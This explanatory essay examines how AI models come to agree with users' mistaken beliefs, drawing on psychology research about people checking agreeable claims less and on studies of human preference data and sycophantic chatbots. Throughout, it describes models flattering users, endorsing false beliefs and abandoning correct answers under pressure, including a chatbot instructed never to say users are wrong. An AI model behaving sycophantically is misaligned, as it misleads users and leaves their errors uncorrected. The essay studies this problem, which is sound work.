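# Sycophantic agreement by AI and the human habit of checking claims against existing beliefs

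## What is content vigilance, and how could agreement get past it?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people guard against misinformation from others. Some of these processes assess the content of a message. Listeners compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they examine a claim more closely if it conflicts with their beliefs. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Companies train these systems partly on human approval. One argument is that if people approve of claims that fit their beliefs without checking them properly, the systems will learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

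### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from the fact that people depend on others for much of what they know. Others are wrong about as often as we are, so if honest error were the only risk, it might be best to believe everyone. But a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best with whatever message produces it, true or false. Listeners with no defence against deception would lose so much that they might be better off not listening. Since people do keep listening to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that they adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

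This kind of vigilance is compatible with trust. Pedestrians on a crowded street trust strangers not to walk into them, but they still loosely track one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues suggested a gloomier view, that the mind accepts statements first and corrects them afterwards. They showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. People they distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as that Patrick is a good father, the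 automatic acceptance disappeared. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, later argued that people are hard to fool, and renamed the checking mechanisms "open vigilance" because they let good messages in as well as keeping bad ones out. So the argument about AI has to rest on a specific gap in defences that mostly work, rather than on an assumption that people are gullible.

Listeners can be vigilant about the speaker or the message. In source vigilance, they judge the speaker's competence and good will, which both depend on the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, you can trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

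In content vigilance, people judge what a message says, regardless of who sends it. They usually do this by plausibility checking, which means comparing a claim with their existing beliefs. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, but Sperber and colleagues propose that a listener has to call up some related beliefs just to understand a remark, and can use those same beliefs to check it. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Understanding her remark brings to mind how long medical training takes, so you notice the conflict without any separate effort. You must then either doubt Lucy or give up the belief that Gil is a doctor. Which you do depends on how far you trust her and how firmly you held the belief. If nothing conflicts, you will probably accept what she said.

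What the check measures is fit with belief, which is a good guide to truth only when the belief is sound. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, draws the consequence for students: someone with a misconception will pass wrong claims that agree with it and object to correct claims that do not. Take a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If she thinks that energy simply gets used up, she will see nothing wrong with the answer that each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy. (In fact some of the energy of motion turns into heat and sound.)

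An argument can still persuade someone to accept a claim that fails the plausibility check. For example, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara, who thinks Steve does, mentions that he has been visiting New York a lot, and Andy now has to consider whether the visits support her conclusion. Weighing reasons this way is also part of content vigilance, but it takes deliberate thought, and people look mainly for reasons that support their own side. Sperber and colleagues think this bias is to be expected if reasoning evolved for persuading others. In a real dispute the bias may even be efficient, since each party finds its own arguments and examines the other's. But without dissent, as when a chatbot agrees with its user, people can end up overconfident or with more extreme views than they started with.

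Much of this account is conjecture. Sperber and colleagues offered it as a synthesis of work in several fields and described some of their assumptions as rather speculative.

### Agreement, flattery and backing down

In ordinary English, a sycophant praises powerful people insincerely to get something from them, according to the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). AI researchers mostly use the term without implying a motive. They roughly mean a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views, wishes or self-image in ways that compromise accuracy or sound judgement. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. While 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the researchers differed considerably over which behaviours count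 as sycophantic.

The argument concerns sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses a belief that the user has stated or implied. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict test, where *c* is the user's claim, *y* is the model's answer and *y\** is the correct answer. Agreement is genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\**, and sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**. For example, a model agrees sycophantically if it answers 5 because the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise the model might simply not know the answer. Many real claims are less clear-cut than arithmetic, and for these *Pander Score* (2026) offers a graded definition, in which the model's support for a factual claim shifts with the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence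 from the user would justify.

Flattery is praise of the user or the user's work beyond what it merits. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which depends on whether the model adopts a position, from praise, which depends on how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. A model can do one without the other. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes, "I think I did something wrong". A model that answers that they did nothing wrong contradicts the user's stated belief but may still flatter them. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar separation inside the models. By adding a vector to a model's internal activations, they could increase or decrease sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement or praise, each with little effect on the others. Training a model to praise less may therefore not reduce its sycophantic agreement.

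Models also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects. The researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed rated this the most sycophantic of 24 behaviours. The exchange ends in agreement, but the user has at least seen the right answer. Agreement from the start is a harder case for content vigilance because the user sees no alternative.

### The argument in steps

Approval training means training a model to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer. The developer shows people alternative answers to the same prompt and records which they choose. Usually the developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score new answers roughly as people would, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The best-known version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Accuracy affects the result only as far as raters notice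 and reward it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that training meant to align models with our values also encourages them to align with our views.

With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People scrutinise a claim less when it fits what they already believe.
2. They therefore tend to approve of answers that agree with them, including wrong answers.
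3. Approval training reinforces what people approve of.
4. So models learn to agree, and the errors that result fall where users look least.

A driver's car keeps failing to start in the morning because the alternator, which recharges the battery while the engine runs, is going bad. He is sure that the battery has worn out. He tells a chatbot about the problem, mentions that a warning light flickers while he drives, and asks whether he needs a new battery. The chatbot shows him two answers and asks which is better. One agrees with him and explains that batteries weaken after a few years and then fail on cold mornings. The other points to the warning light, suggests that the alternator is at fault, and advises him to measure the voltage with the engine running before he buys anything.

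The agreeing answer fits what he remembers about old batteries and cold mornings, so he reads on. The answer about the alternator clashes with what he believes, so he checks it for flaws and soon notices that a loose wire could also explain the light. He picks the agreeing answer in good faith, because he noticed a problem only in the other one. The developer collects many such choices, about diets and tax returns as well as cars, and trains the model towards the kind of answer people chose. Some months later, another driver with a failing alternator and the same belief asks the same question and gets only the agreeing answer. She buys a new battery, and because it comes charged, the car starts for a few days and the advice looks right.

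The model's statement to her is a belief-confirming error, a false statement that matches what the user already believes. The episode is a case of false confirmation because she was wrong, the model made the same mistake, and no one corrected it.

If a shop assistant had agreed so readily that she needed a new battery, source vigilance might have made her wonder whether he just wanted the sale. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, builds on this difference. People watch for speakers who adjust what they say to please them, but a model's agreement results from an optimisation process and may lack the signs that give a human flatterer away. The chatbot has no visible stake in her decision, though the company that runs it may have one. Kubsch makes a related point against Mercier's optimism about human defences. A confident human speaker risks their reputation if they are wrong,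 so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. A chatbot's confident manner has no such backing, so the user has to judge the content instead, and here the chatbot's answer contains the same mistake as the driver's own belief. Maynard's is the published account closest to the argument as a whole, but he offers it as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

The links between these steps are weaker than they look in a numbered list. A person can overlook an error in an answer without preferring that answer. Less scrutiny is most likely to lead to more approval when people compare answers side by side, as the first driver did. The rater needs to hold a false belief but doesn't need to be vain, and a rater who knows about alternators will choose the other answer. If a paid rater judges answers to a prompt that somebody else wrote, the answer that fits the rater's beliefs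 gets through most easily, so a model might learn to repeat popular opinions instead of agreeing with the user.

Most specialists still accept the links. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5 per cent of researchers agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, and 88.7 per cent agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. These are informed opinions, but they don't establish whether users prefer sycophantic responses because they scrutinise them less or simply because they enjoy agreement.

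### Two ways to miss more errors

The claim that users miss more errors when the errors agree with them can mean two things, and signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing judgements made under uncertainty, separates them. Discrimination is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Response bias is a person's overall readiness to accept claims, true or false. (Kubsch uses the terms sensitivity and criterion.)

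To measure them, an experimenter counts hits, which are false statements the user catches, and false alarms, which are true statements the user wrongly rejects. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *c* means the user is more ready to accept statements. The invented figures below are for a user who reads 100 false and 100 true statements.

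| User | Hits | False alarms | Errors missed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Readier to accept | 69 | 7 | 31 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Poorer discrimination | 69 | 31 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Missed errors rise from 16 to 31 in both cases. The user who has become readier to accept claims also wrongly rejects fewer true statements, only 7, so her total mistakes rise from 32 to 38. If her discrimination worsens instead, the total rises to 62.

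Accepting claims more readily when they match existing beliefs may even be sensible. If a driver is usually right about cars, most statements that agree with her will be true, and checking every one would waste her time. The habit becomes harmful when statements that agree with her are often false, as they would be from an AI trained to be sycophantic.

The remedies differ too. Warning the driver to be more suspicious can make her less ready to accept what she reads, and cause more false alarms, but it won't help her identify which diagnosis is wrong. Kubsch accordingly treats a misconception as a failure of discrimination, meaning that the person lacks the knowledge that would expose the error. The driver could get that knowledge from a voltmeter reading or from somebody who knows about alternators. An experimenter who shows people only wrong answers can count the errors they miss, but can't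 determine whether a user has grown more accepting or can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. To distinguish the two, the experimenter also has to include true statements that agree with the user.

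## Do people check claims less when the claims fit their beliefs?

The first step of the argument is that people scrutinise a claim less when it fits what they already believe. Psychologists were testing this idea decades before chatbots existed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from logic puzzles, which have right answers. An experimenter can therefore show people good and bad arguments for things they already believe and see whether they notice the difference.

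### Logic puzzles with believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Suppose instead that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. Most people would still agree that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this no longer follows, because both premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

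In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave puzzles like these to students at Plymouth Polytechnic, usually inside short passages that read like newspaper articles. They asked the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say whether a conclusion followed. The table shows the percentage of yes answers.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
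|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 46 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 66 | 62 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 67 | 53 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92 per cent of believable conclusions, whether the argument was valid or invalid. When the conclusion was hard to believe, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive", they accepted 46 per cent of the valid arguments and 8 per cent of the invalid ones. In the later experiments, students accepted more valid than invalid arguments for believable conclusions, but the gap was at most about half as wide as for unbelievable ones.

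So belief seems to have affected both response bias and discrimination. Students were much more willing to accept conclusions they believed, and worse at telling whether those conclusions followed from the premises. If rejecting an invalid argument counts as a hit, discrimination (*d′*) in the second experiment is about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, while response bias (*c*) falls from about 0.7 to −0.4. The discrimination figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers and, when response bias differs this much, depend heavily on the assumptions of the signal detection model.

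Evans and colleagues suggested that people might accept a conclusion they agree with without checking the logic, and check it only when they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this selective scrutiny and compare it with the explanation that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. For example, the premises of the second cigarette puzzle don't rule out its conclusion. A student who thinks this means the conclusion follows may check every argument equally carefully and still rely on belief when the premises don't settle the question.

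The students' explanations fit selective scrutiny a little better. In the first experiment, 22 students accepted an invalid argument for a believable conclusion. When they explained why, only 6 mentioned both premises, and 14 brought in something irrelevant. But people often make up reasons after the fact, so this is weak evidence about how the students reached their answers.

Response times suggest that people do some checking even when they already believe the conclusion. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, which measured how long people spent inspecting the problems, also concludes that people notice such conflicts and need time to resolve them. Someone who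 ignored the logic whenever they believed the conclusion would have no conflict to resolve in those cases. It seems more likely that people check these arguments lightly, or check them and then side with their beliefs, than that they don't check at all.

### Arguments and test results that people dislike

Syllogisms are an odd test because participants have to ignore whether the conclusion is true, which is usually what matters. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used more ordinary arguments. They surveyed students' opinions and, four to six weeks later, showed 54 of them a pair of short opposing arguments on each of seven issues. On the death penalty, one argument was for abolishing it because innocent people might receive it, and the other was for keeping it because an executed murderer can't commit another crime. The students rated how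 well each conclusion followed from its premise. The instructions stressed that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion.

On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. When they then had three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, they tended to write more if they disagreed with it, and most of what they wrote in those cases was against it. The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol tests for drivers, which students said they knew least about.

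Edwards and Smith's explanation is similar to Sperber and colleagues' account of plausibility checking. In both, people scrutinize an argument more closely only when it conflicts with a belief. But in Edwards and Smith's model, readers search their memory for material to undermine the argument and pay much less attention to what might be right about it.

People who check a claim more don't always check it better. In a second experiment, 85 students considered a single argument against the death penalty. Those who disagreed with it listed 5.2 arguments on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. But those who disagreed and felt strongly about the issue often repeated the same objection in different words. Nobody can say exactly how strong each argument was, so the experiments show that students were harsher on arguments they disagreed with, but not whether they were better at finding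 real flaws.

A study described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* controlled for much of the effect of knowing one side's arguments better. It used left-wing and right-wing arguments built from essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with different conclusions. Participants still rated the version that matched their own politics higher. Knowing more about politics doesn't seem to prevent this. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports that people argued against opposing political arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically, and that their attitudes hardened as a result, especially among the politically sophisticated.

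People are also harder on results they don't want to be true. Edwards and Smith describe a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which participants tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly made people prone to pancreatic disorders. The experimenters had made up the deficiency and rigged the test, which they said could take anywhere from 10 seconds to two minutes. Participants who seemed to have the deficiency waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding the test was complete. They also rated it as less accurate and were more likely to think of other explanations for the result. Decision Science News recounts that Ditto and Lopez found a similar difference in how people judged a student. Participants who disliked him turned over a few cards of information about him and then stopped, while those with a kinder view kept looking for something nice to say.

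Wanting something to be true is different from believing it, though the two are hard to separate here. Most students presumably both hoped and believed that they were healthy, and a surprising test result deserves a second look. A study by Ziva Kunda comes closer to isolating the effect of wanting. She gave men and women an argument that caffeine contributes to a disease that only women could get. Neither group probably knew much about the subject, but the women found the argument weaker. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusions they want only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable.

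These experiments mostly compare agreement with disagreement and leave out claims about which the reader has no view, so they can't show whether agreement lowers scrutiny or disagreement raises it. On Edwards and Smith's model, disagreement raises it, because people take arguments at face value until something conflicts with their beliefs. That is still enough for the argument about AI, which requires only that users check errors less when the errors agree with them than when they don't. But if the model is right, someone with no opinion is about as likely to accept an error as someone who already believes it.

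### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed people their own arguments as if someone who disagreed with them had written them. They gave 237 people five logic puzzles online and asked them to justify each answer. Then they showed the puzzles again, each with an answer and justification supposedly from another participant, and let people change their answers. For one puzzle, they misled participants about their original answer and presented their real answer and justification as the other person's.

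About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They were fairly good at picking out the bad ones, rejecting 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right answers. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures, 69 and 43 per cent. By checking more strictly, participants caught many more errors but also rejected about two in five good arguments.

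The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own arguments before the switch. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Those who later missed the switch changed 24 per cent of their right answers and 20 per cent of their wrong ones. Having to give reasons therefore did not help them identify their mistakes, although they could find many of the same flaws a few minutes later when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

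Participants in this experiment thought both that the argument was somebody else's and that they had given a different answer, so part of the effect may come from authorship and not from disagreement. The remaining sample was also skewed, because people who had solved the puzzle correctly were more likely to notice the switch and drop out of the analysis. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention. That could explain why they missed the switch, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones.

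### Agreement before any deliberate thought

Searching for counterarguments takes effort, but claims that people agree with gain some of their advantage in the time it takes to read a sentence. In *That's My Truth*, Gilead, Sela and Maril (2019) asked people to decide as fast as they could whether statements of opinion were grammatical. According to Jarrett (2018), in *Our brains rapidly and automatically process opinions we agree with*, the researchers wrote 88 statements in Hebrew, for example that the internet has made people more isolated, or more sociable. Some versions contained a mistake of gender or number. Participants said which opinions they shared only after they had judged the grammar.

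People confirmed that a sentence was grammatical more quickly when they agreed with it, even though their opinion was irrelevant to the task. Agreement did not affect how quickly they identified ungrammatical sentences. In the last of the four studies, participants judged whether a statement such as "coriander is tasty" was positive or negative. They answered yes to either question more quickly when they shared the opinion, which suggests that agreement makes it easier to say yes to almost any question about the statement.

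The design builds on earlier work with facts by Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann. They found that people with relevant knowledge quickly reject false statements, even while busy with another task, and that this rejection interferes when the task requires them to answer yes. Their results support the idea that people check plausibility as part of understanding what they read. Gilead and colleagues found that opinions affect responses in a similar way, so a claim that conflicts with someone's opinion may feel false to them before they have considered it. But confirming more quickly that a sentence is grammatical is very different from believing a false statement. The opinion experiments show how agreement could make a claim easier to accept, but they provide little evidence about how many errors people miss as a result.

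### News that suits the reader's politics

There is much more evidence on how people judge news, where researchers know which stories are true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 experimental articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In every experiment, people rated the accuracy of both true stories and stories that fact-checkers had found to be false. They rated the true stories as much more accurate, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

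When people did misjudge stories, they erred more by doubting true ones than by believing false ones. If readers rated accuracy from 0 to 10 and gave true stories an average of 6 and false stories an average of 3, for example, they would be 4 points away from the right rating on true stories but only 3 points away on false ones. Pfänder and Altay found a difference in this direction, with a *d* of 0.32. They conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news.

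Some of the experiments used stories that favoured one political side. Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that people were better or worse at telling true stories from false ones when the stories suited their politics. But people were considerably more sceptical of stories that went against their politics (*d* = 0.78). On these figures, political agreement changes response bias but leaves discrimination about the same, so readers accept more stories from their own side, both true and false.

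This differs from the syllogisms, where believable conclusions seemed to make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. One possible reason is that a syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, so a student who looks harder can find the flaw. A reader who becomes suspicious of a story about a senator's expenses usually doesn't know enough to tell whether it is true, so they become more suspicious of true and false stories alike. If that is right, how much people lose by checking lightly depends on whether they could have learned anything by looking closer.

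The news experiments may also understate the problem in the case of AI. A story can suit a conservative reader's politics even if the reader has no view on whether it happened, whereas the driver in the earlier example specifically believed that his battery had worn out. False news chosen by fact-checkers is also likely to be easier to recognise than a common mistake about car batteries. But these experiments are by far the largest body of evidence here, and they show no sign that readers stop caring about the truth when a story suits their politics.

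### Are people too trusting or too suspicious?

Hugo Mercier would expect the general tilt towards doubt. In a 2017 review of research on gullibility, he argued that epistemic vigilance is conservative, meaning that people reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Mercier argues that humans evolved to be more open to communication, rather than starting out gullible and slowly learning to resist liars in an arms race. Chimpanzees generally ignore someone pointing to help them find something, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. If our ancestors were similar, humans started out closed to most communication and became more open as they got better at telling which messages were safe to accept. When people can't tell, they fall back on the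 older habit and keep the belief they already had.

Mercier also thinks psychologists have made people look more stubborn than they are. When researchers give people a short logical or mathematical problem that most get wrong, then show them a good argument for the right answer, people change their minds quite easily, even if they were sure of themselves. In one much-cited experiment, supporters of the Iraq war did become more supportive after learning that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But Mercier says he knows of only about two documented cases like this, compared with dozens or even hundreds of experiments in which people moved towards the evidence, though often not far enough.

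Mercier gives vaccination as an example of people rejecting good information. In every society, he says, a few per cent of people firmly oppose vaccines and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent are hesitant. Their stated reasons vary widely. People once worried that smallpox inoculation would turn them into cows, and more recently that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. But they share the feeling that it can't be right to inject a healthy baby with something related to a disease. Mercier concludes that the stories don't create the opposition, because people already feel uneasy about vaccines and pick up whatever justification is going round.

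This is a strong reply to the view that people believe whatever they hear, but a weaker one to the claim that they check agreeable statements less. The parents in Mercier's example reject sound medical advice because it conflicts with their intuition, and accept a false story about autism because it fits. Both errors come from comparing claims with existing beliefs. A conservative check, one that mostly protects what people already think, can therefore let through errors that agree with them. The average tilt towards doubt that Pfänder and Altay found doesn't contradict this, since it covers agreeable and disagreeable news together.

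Mercier could answer that repeating an error people already believe does little further harm. That can be true even if people barely check such errors.

### When a lighter check makes sense

Edwards and Smith make a case for checking agreeable claims less closely. Looking for a flaw takes work, so it is worth doing only if there is a fair chance of finding one, and an argument is more likely to contain a mistake if its conclusion seems improbable. Scientists likewise look for a mistake in their procedure when an experiment contradicts a well-established principle, but usually move on when the result is what they expected.

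Agreement can also be real evidence. Suppose that a woman answers yes-or-no questions about cars and gets 80 per cent right, and that she compares her answers with those of a mechanic who also gets 80 per cent right and works independently. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4. So they agree on 68, and the answer they share is right about 94 per cent of the time. In general, if the two are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

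*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

If checking an answer takes her five minutes and always catches any mistake, which would otherwise waste an hour, she should check only when they disagree, as people in the experiments tend to do. When they agree, only about 6 per cent of the answers are wrong, so a check would save her about three and a half minutes on average, less than the five it takes. When they disagree, her own answer is right only half the time, and a check saves her 30 minutes on average.

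The calculation assumes that the mechanic works independently. If he repeats whatever she says, they agree on all 100 questions and are right on 80, so she learns nothing from his agreement. Checking would then save 12 minutes per question, more than twice the time it takes. If he repeats her answer half the time and otherwise works independently, their agreed answers are right about 86 per cent of the time. Agreement can also be uninformative when he isn't trying to please her. If they both learned about cars from the same faulty manual, they will share its mistakes, and their agreement on those points is no evidence that they are right.

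The reliability of her own beliefs also matters. Edwards and Smith don't call their participants fully rational, partly because people don't always form their opinions on subjects such as abortion in a sensible way. On a question that misleads most people, she might be right only 20 per cent of the time. If an independent mechanic who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with her, the chance that they are right rises to 50 per cent. Agreement that merely echoed her view would leave it at 20 per cent.

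If the mechanic is independent and she is right her usual 80 per cent of the time, she can check lightly because his disagreements show her where to look. He disagrees with her on 32 questions out of 100, including 16 of the 20 she gets wrong. A mechanic who always agrees with her doesn't alert her to any of her mistakes.

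## Do people reward AI answers that agree with them?

The argument requires people to prefer agreeable answers as well as check them less closely. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. But people don't always choose what they say they want, so the answers they pick and the ratings they give chatbots after talking to them are better evidence of whether they prefer agreement.

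### Choices in the training data

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers read two answers to the same prompt and chose the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

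P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

For each feature *i*, φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ reflects how much the feature seems to matter to raters, and the logistic function σ turns the weighted total into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

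Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative manner sometimes predicted their choices better. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability that an answer would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with one of the strongest features would beat an otherwise similar answer about 56 per cent of the time.

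The feature combines preferences with beliefs, so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian counts as a match, though nobody would call it sycophancy. The argument also concerns a specific comparison, between a wrong answer that agrees with the user and a right answer that disagrees. The weight for agreement favours the first, and the weight for truthfulness favours the second. If the two weights were equal and the answers differed in no other way, the regression would give each answer an even chance of being preferred.

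Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets of human choices, including HH-RLHF (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). A grading model judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

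| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Overall, then, raters have a small preference for agreement, and some of it is a preference for correct answers. When a user makes a valid factual claim, the answer that agrees is usually the correct one. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who care only about accuracy will therefore seem to prefer agreement.

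Invalid claims are the better test, and the results for them differ across datasets. The preference for undeserved agreement is largest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves and so are most likely to hold the belief in question. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The argument predicts the larger preference in Chatbot Arena, but the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers. An invalid claim about morals or relationships, such as that it was fine to read a sister's messages, is also quite different from a mistake about a car battery. Across all kinds of claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely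 than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and that there was almost no difference in Community Alignment.

### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also directly compared answers that correct a user with answers that agree. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that heat and temperature are the same thing or that sound can travel through a vacuum. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer just corrects the user, another corrects the user and explains why, and a third agrees and argues for the false belief. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

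Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from people's choices. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. That figure is probably high largely because the corrections came without explanations, since a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. The reward model did worst on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 had rated most likely to be true. On these, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time even when the correction included an explanation.

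Crowdworkers made the same comparison between the agreeing answer and the explained correction. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

This resembles the case of the driver who has to choose between the battery and the alternator, except that the crowdworkers had not stated the false belief themselves. The agreeing answer was not meant to agree with them. Some may have shared the misconception, in which case the false answer passed their plausibility check. Others may have had no view and found the argument for the falsehood more convincing. Either way, a crowdworker who preferred the false answer had probably missed the error. Sharma and colleagues expected outsiders to give more reliable feedback than believers would, so the experiment may understate how often believers would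 choose wrongly.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user gave it a genuine reason to change. The soft-sycophantic version had to affirm the user first, then raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts, and never tell users they were wrong. A baseline version had no extra instructions.

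Before letting anyone talk to them, Naveed and Fain tested all four on published benchmarks. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| Baseline | 54.3 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 24.6 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 58.8 | 40.7 |
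| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 71.6 | 62.7 |

The four versions did about equally well on the neutral questions, which test general knowledge, so the instructions hadn't reduced any version's general knowledge. In the pressure test, which used different questions, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, and the hard-sycophantic version ended up right only 8.7 per cent of the time. The last column covers cases in which the model read each side's account of the same quarrel and told both people that they were not at fault.

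In the first study, 200 people in the United States each discussed three policy questions with one version of the chatbot. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, the objective version's respect and satisfaction ratings were significantly lower than those of every other version, and its trust rating was significantly lower than the baseline's.

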